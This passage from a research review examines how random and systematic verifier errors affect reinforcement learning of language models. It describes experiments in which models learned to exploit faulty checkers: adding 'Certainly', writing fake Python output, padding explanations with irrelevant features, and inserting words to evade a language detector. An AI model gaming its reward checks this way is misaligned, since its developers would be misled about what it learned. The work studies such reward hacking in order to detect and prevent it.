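If a model improves under purely random rewards, its improvement with 40% of the rewards flipped is weak evidence that it learned from the remaining signal. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the model gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with coin flips, a difference of 7.7. Suppose a run with noisy rewards had gained 26 points. That would be 89% of the gain from correct rewards, but only about 60% of the advantage of correct rewards over coin flips (4.6 of 7.7 points).

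This subtraction is only a rough guide, because correct rewards may improve the model in a different way. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first used more code and then less, as its answers in ordinary language became more accurate.

A comparison run with uninformative rewards shows how serious the problem is in a given setup. Lv and colleagues and Rad and colleagues did not get the gains in such runs that they saw at lower noise levels. Zhu and Kang found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a format-only reward worked at least as well as training it on wrong labels. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such comparison runs as a standard control, along with tests on several model families.

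### The reliance on Qwen models

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Gupta and Joshi warn that contamination may undermine every result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Cai and colleagues' main experiments use the same models and benchmarks. Egashira and colleagues avoided leaked test problems by generating new arithmetic problems, though a model can still begin training with habits that help it solve them.

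Other model families have sometimes tolerated noise less well than Qwen, as OLMo3-7B did on that arithmetic task and Llama-3.1-8B in Lv and colleagues' experiment. But in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B lost far more than Llama-3.2-3B at the same error rates, so we can't reliably predict how well one model will tolerate noise from the results for another.

Most of the evidence also comes from small models. Gupta and Joshi report that the trained models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. Zhu and Kang trained much larger ones, but on annotators' mistakes rather than random errors.

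## Errors the model can learn to trigger or avoid

The argument for tolerating noise does not apply to systematic errors, because training can make the feature that triggers them more or less common. J at the start of a run can then be a poor predictor of how the run ends.

### How training changes the error rates

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and every response that contains a certain phrase. Out of 1,000 responses, 100 contain the phrase, and 10 of those are correct. Of the other 900, 190 are correct. The verifier accepts 90 of the 800 wrong responses, so its FPR is about 11% and its J is 0.89. If the errors were random, training would be only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier.

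But a response with the phrase always earns a reward of 1, while a response without it earns 0.21 on average, so training makes the phrase more common. If the phrase spreads to every response, and responses with it are still correct 10% of the time, accuracy falls from 20% to 10% even though J is never negative. At that point the FPR is 100% and J is 0.

A different phrase could have the opposite effect. If 60 of the 100 responses with the phrase and 140 of the other 900 are correct, accuracy again starts at 20%. As the phrase spreads, accuracy rises to 60%. Further training does not tend to raise it, because every response then earns the same reward.

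The false negative rate (FNR) usually falls during training. If the verifier rejects correct answers in one format, the model learns to use that format less, provided it has another way of giving a correct answer.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They also note that error rates can change without any trigger. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

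### A warning from earlier theory

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analysed this kind of error well before RLVR. They considered an agent that moves between states (the situations it can be in) and observes a reward in each. In a corrupt state, the observed reward differs from the true one by the same amount on every visit. In one of their examples, a boat-racing game, an agent earned points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

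They prove that if the reward in any state can be corrupted in any way, no agent can reliably do well. The rewards an agent observes could be accurate, or the true rewards could be exactly the reverse. The agent cannot tell which from its observations, so it acts the same way in both cases, and if it does well in one it does badly in the other.

A second theorem assumes that only two states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that most states have a fairly high true reward. Even in this easy environment, an agent that maximises observed reward will, in the worst case, settle in a state that looks best but is almost worthless. If 100 states are open to corruption, it earns 0.01 per step when it could have earned 1. More time doesn't help, because the false reward is the same on every visit. An agent that knows about the corruption and tries to infer the true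 rewards can do just as badly, because it can't tell from its observations which states are corrupt.

These theorems show that a low error rate does not guarantee successful training, since two corrupt states in a hundred can be enough to ruin it. But they describe the worst case, so they do not show that a few errors usually ruin training. Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent learn the reward of each state from several other states. If at most q states are corrupt and the agent can check each reward from more than 2q states, a majority vote always finds the true reward. The closest equivalent in RLVR would be several verifiers that do not share faults.

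Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has yet extended the mathematical model of random errors in GRPO to exploitable errors. The evidence on language models therefore comes mainly from experiments.

### Rejecting a common format

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors using the same arithmetic task, models and settings as for random flips. They built one fault at a time into an otherwise perfect verifier. The table shows accuracy on new problems after training.

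| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct responses that use LaTeX display code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct responses that lack LaTeX display code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
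| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

LaTeX display code, which sets a formula on its own line, was the most common formatting pattern in clean training. When the verifier rejected correct responses that used it, both models first stopped using it and then learned from accurate rewards. Both finished within half a point of clean training.

Rejecting responses without the code barely hurt Qwen's performance, but OLMo finished 8.9 points behind. This is surprising because clean training leads the models to use the code anyway. Egashira and colleagues say systematic false negatives delay learning, which fits the other three results. For OLMo, the falling learning rate again makes it impossible to tell a delay from a plateau.

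A more extreme verifier rejected every response that a language-detection program classified as English. At first it rejected nearly all correct responses, so J was close to 0. Both models still learned the task, but the delay was longer than with the format rule because they first had to find a response the verifier would accept. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the program misclassify its English responses.

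"Delay" here refers only to arithmetic accuracy. A user who wanted a clear answer in English would consider both models damaged. The recovery also required an alternative. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects every response in some subject area, the model has nothing to learn from in that area, and more training does not help.

### Accepting near misses

Some verifiers accept approximate answers, for example to allow for measurement error. Egashira and colleagues imitated this by accepting any answer within a fixed percentage of the correct one. If the correct answer is 79.637, a 10% tolerance allows answers from about 71.7 to 87.6.

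By about step 50, the false positive rate was close to 100%. Almost every response received the reward, so rewards within each group barely differed, and accuracy levelled off. Accuracy did not collapse, because exact answers still received the same reward as nearly correct ones.

The plateau hurt OLMo more than its single-attempt score suggests. With 16 attempts per problem, OLMo solved 75.8% of problems before any training and 70.4% after training with the 10% tolerance. It had become more consistent but could solve fewer problems.

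Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted answers by allowing errors only above the right answer, or only below it. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided tolerance pushed the models towards overestimating or underestimating.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model's estimates scatter around whatever value it aims for. If the verifier accepts 90 to 110, the model earns the most reward by aiming for 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, it rejects about half the attempts aimed at 100, so aiming for 105 earns more. The second verifier accepts fewer wrong answers than the first, but it rewards the model for moving away from the right one.

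### Accepting a keyword

Gupta and Joshi report that language models used as judges tend to accept too many responses, sometimes because of superficial features. Egashira and colleagues imitated this by accepting every response that contained a chosen word.

With "Certainly", the models mostly put the word at the start and then worked through the problem correctly. Qwen's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 64.3% and levelled off. Much of this gain may not reflect new skill, since sampling the untrained model less randomly was enough to raise its accuracy to 53.3%.

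With "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by made-up output. In one example, the right answer was 79.637 and the model gave −33.054. Accuracy fell almost to zero for both models.

The verifier still accepted every correct response in these runs, so J cannot have been negative. The sign rule for random errors fails here because J averages over all responses and does not show which kinds of response training will make more common. The English rule and the "python" rule together show that the initial J is a poor guide to how training will end. With the English rule, J began near 0 and the run ended well, while Egashira and colleagues report that training can collapse completely even when the initial FPR is very low.

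The main patterns held across random seeds, in OLMo3-32B and with two other training algorithms. The one exception was a run with Dr. GRPO, where accuracy under the near-miss rule plateaued until about step 200 and then declined slightly.

### Which triggers take over

To explain why one word caused a plateau and the other a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

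C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) · Σ A*ᵢ

Here Sₜ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A*ᵢ is the advantage that response i would get with a perfect verifier. C(t) is the average of A*ᵢ over the responses in Sₜ. It is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. In the example with 1,000 responses, treated as a single group, the first phrase has a conditional advantage of −0.25 and the second has +1.

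They then replaced the single words with three-word phrases, which indicate a particular behaviour more reliably. They collected 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model and looked for phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained a separate model for each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and each of a random quarter of the 119 phrases with a negative one. The table gives an example of each of their four cases.

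| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Final true reward | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 | Uses the phrase in addition steps |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 | Uses the phrase in correct solutions |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt instead of answering |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 | Solves problems without the phrase |

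If a trigger has a positive conditional advantage and is frequent, it spreads and fairly good responses become more common with it, so accuracy rises and then levels off. A rare trigger can lead to the same result, because it spreads along with correct solutions. If the conditional advantage is negative, a frequent trigger causes training to spread a harmful behaviour and accuracy collapses, while a rare trigger fades and training proceeds almost as if the verifier were perfect.

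In the last case, "let me verify" faded even though the verifier rewarded it every time it appeared. Egashira and colleagues say this happened because the true reward did not reinforce the phrase, but the model never received the true reward in these runs. A more likely explanation is competition between responses that earn the same reward. In Rad and colleagues' model, the correct solution that is most common at the start gradually replaces the others. The same should happen when some of the rewarded solutions are wrong. If correct answers become common first, almost every response earns the reward and the phrase no longer offers an advantage.

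The frequencies of the two negative triggers differ only by a factor of about two, so frequency alone probably doesn't explain why one run was near-perfect and the other collapsed. The prompt contains the words "reason step by step", so the model could produce that trigger by copying. Each phrase had only one run, of at most 300 steps, and 18 runs hit a time limit before reaching 300. The experiments support the general pattern, but they don't establish a frequency below which a harmful trigger is safe.

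#### Triggers that work only some of the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the verifier accept wrong responses containing "python" only some of the time. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell as before, then began to recover after about step 100, but reached a lower level than with clean training. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier.

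Gupta and Joshi's explanation for the result at 50%, that the conditional advantage was too low, cannot be right. The conditional advantage depends only on the true reward, not on how often the verifier rewards the trigger.

Comparing average rewards gives a better explanation. If responses with "python" are nearly always wrong, they earn about 0.5 on average when the trigger works half the time, so an honest attempt earns more once the model solves more than half of the problems without the trigger. When the trigger works 80% of the time, the model needs more than 80% accuracy, and when it always works, an honest attempt can never earn more. This could also explain Qwen's late recovery, although Egashira and colleagues did not test it.

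#### The same error in another model

Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the error tied to that word had no effect. With the "Certainly" error, its score levelled off far below the other models'. Under the near-miss rule, it collapsed at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already give nearly correct answers, so rewarding them left little incentive to improve.

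Some triggers are hard to produce. In another set of runs, the verifier accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range. In most of these runs, the FPR stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. Wide ranges and ranges near the length that responses reached in clean training were easier to exploit. In those runs, the FPR rose to around 50% and accuracy came closer to a plateau.

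Combining errors makes the outcome even harder to predict. Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" rule with the rejection of English, with the rejection taking priority. OLMo collapsed completely, but Qwen was only delayed, because it switched to Chinese and had little reason to write "Certainly".

### Using a perfect verifier now and then

A developer with a perfect but expensive verifier could use it for only some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this with the near-miss, "Certainly" and "python" rules.

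Using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps was enough to turn the plateaus into little more than delays. The models usually kept the trigger, and the faulty verifier's false positive rate still rose to nearly 100%. But once the faulty verifier accepted everything, it gave every response in a group the same reward, so it no longer influenced the models. The perfect verifier then provided the only useful updates, and the models learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning.

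For "python", the models still collapsed with a perfect verifier every 10 steps, though a little more slowly. Using it every second step prevented the collapse. This is probably because the faulty verifier harms training before it starts to accept everything, and one corrective step in ten cannot undo the harm from the other nine. A developer who doesn't know which kind of error a verifier has would therefore need the perfect verifier for up to half of the training steps.

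### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Researchers planted all of these errors, but the errors in the leaky MBPP tests that Zhang studied were there from the start. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before the data existed.

Zhang compared rewards from the original tests on 250 problems with rewards from MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests, keeping everything else the same, and then scored the models on 292 other problems using the extended kind of test set.

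In the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, the original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward, but the model trained with them finished only 0.20 points behind on the new problems. The upper confidence limit for this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

The limit still allows a loss that is large relative to the gains, because neither version learned much. Both gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points on the new MBPP problems and less than 2 points on the others, so a loss of 1.5 points would have erased more than half of the gain. The measured gap of 0.20 points is small even compared with these gains.

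Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set and found that about 48% were actually wrong. In most of the other cases, the larger tests were at fault, for example because they rejected a valid program or used an invalid input.

#### Why the leaks did little harm

Zhang found no sign that the model had learned to exploit the tests. Untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, and the weak tests failed to filter them out. Zhang also trained models from two of the three families for 800 steps and found no growth in the share of groups where every rewarded program was wrong. The evidence was strong in one family, but in the other Zhang could easily have missed a moderate increase.

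One reason may be that each gap in the tests affects only one problem. A program that handles most cases but fails on negative numbers might pass the weak tests for one problem and fail those for the next, so no single habit earns an undeserved reward everywhere. Writing "Certainly", by contrast, earns a reward on every arithmetic question, so its benefit accumulates throughout training. A test program that accepted anything containing a particular line of code would be much more dangerous, even if it made fewer mistakes at first.

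The leaks were also predictable before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of undeserved rewards on each problem during training. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the undeserved rewards.

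A high training reward can therefore greatly overstate what a model has learned, even when the tests have not made the model worse. But the result covers only models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on short programming problems. A larger model might find exploits that these models could not.

### Auditing a verifier before training

Zhang's audit predicts where undeserved rewards will go, but not how much harm they will do. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the harm. They needed a task with an exact true score, so they chose access rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's level of authorisation. The model had to explain each decision by naming the features responsible. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can work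 out exactly which features matter. Naming those features raises an explanation's true score, and naming irrelevant ones lowers it.

Before training, they gave each faulty verifier a set of prepared explanations, some accurate and others incomplete, wrong or padded with irrelevant features. They measured two things:

- The selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half.
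- The sign of the gap shows whether the verifier scores explanations too high on average, which they call optimistic, or too low, which they call pessimistic.

They then trained a model with four billion parameters for 150 steps with each verifier. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Final true score | Outcome |
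|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Clean training |
| Checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | Exploited by padding |
| Checks only whether the important features are present | 0.132 | 0.692 | Exploited by padding |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 | Little left to learn from |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 | Little harm |
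| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 | Diluted |
| Confuses three similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |

The two exploited verifiers did not penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to name more of them. In one late example, it named eight features when only three mattered. On new problems, the first of these verifiers gave the model an average score of 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667.

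The verifier that checked only the decision failed because 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The model already got nearly every decision right, so all the responses in a group usually earned the same reward.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a model will exploit an optimistic verifier with a substantial selection error, while a pessimistic one only dilutes the reward. If the selection error is small, neither does much harm. In the audit, a language model used as a judge turned out to be slightly pessimistic, with a selection error of only 0.090, and the model trained with it scored 0.865, about the same as with the exact verifier. The researchers had expected the trained model to exploit this judge because the judge's scores early in training were too high.

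With 15% misreadings, both runs finished below the starting score, which dilution alone would not explain, since it only weakens the updates. Compared with clean training, the average drop in score was almost as large as the drop from padding.

This does not directly contradict the argument about random errors, because the effect of the random misreadings on the reward depended on which features a response named. The misreadings could therefore also change the average direction of the update. At a misreading rate of 15%, about 80% of responses had at least one misread feature.

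#### How far the prediction can be trusted

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula in which the damage is proportional to the selection error and to the share of steps that produce an update. At the same selection error and share of steps, optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. They fitted the formula after the first set of runs, so only the later replications test its predictions.

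In ten replications with other software and two different models, the first padding-prone verifier always lowered the score, by more than two standard errors in seven cases. But the losses were smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for the same selection error. The audit therefore seems better at predicting the kind of failure than its size. It also needs a short trial run to detect verifiers that soon give every response the same reward.

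More basically, the audit can reveal a weakness only if some of the prepared responses trigger it. The padded explanations exposed the missing penalty because the researchers had thought to include them. An audit would miss Egashira and colleagues' "python" rule if none of the prepared responses contained that word. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training. This would reveal a trigger that nobody had anticipated, though possibly only after the model had learned to use it.
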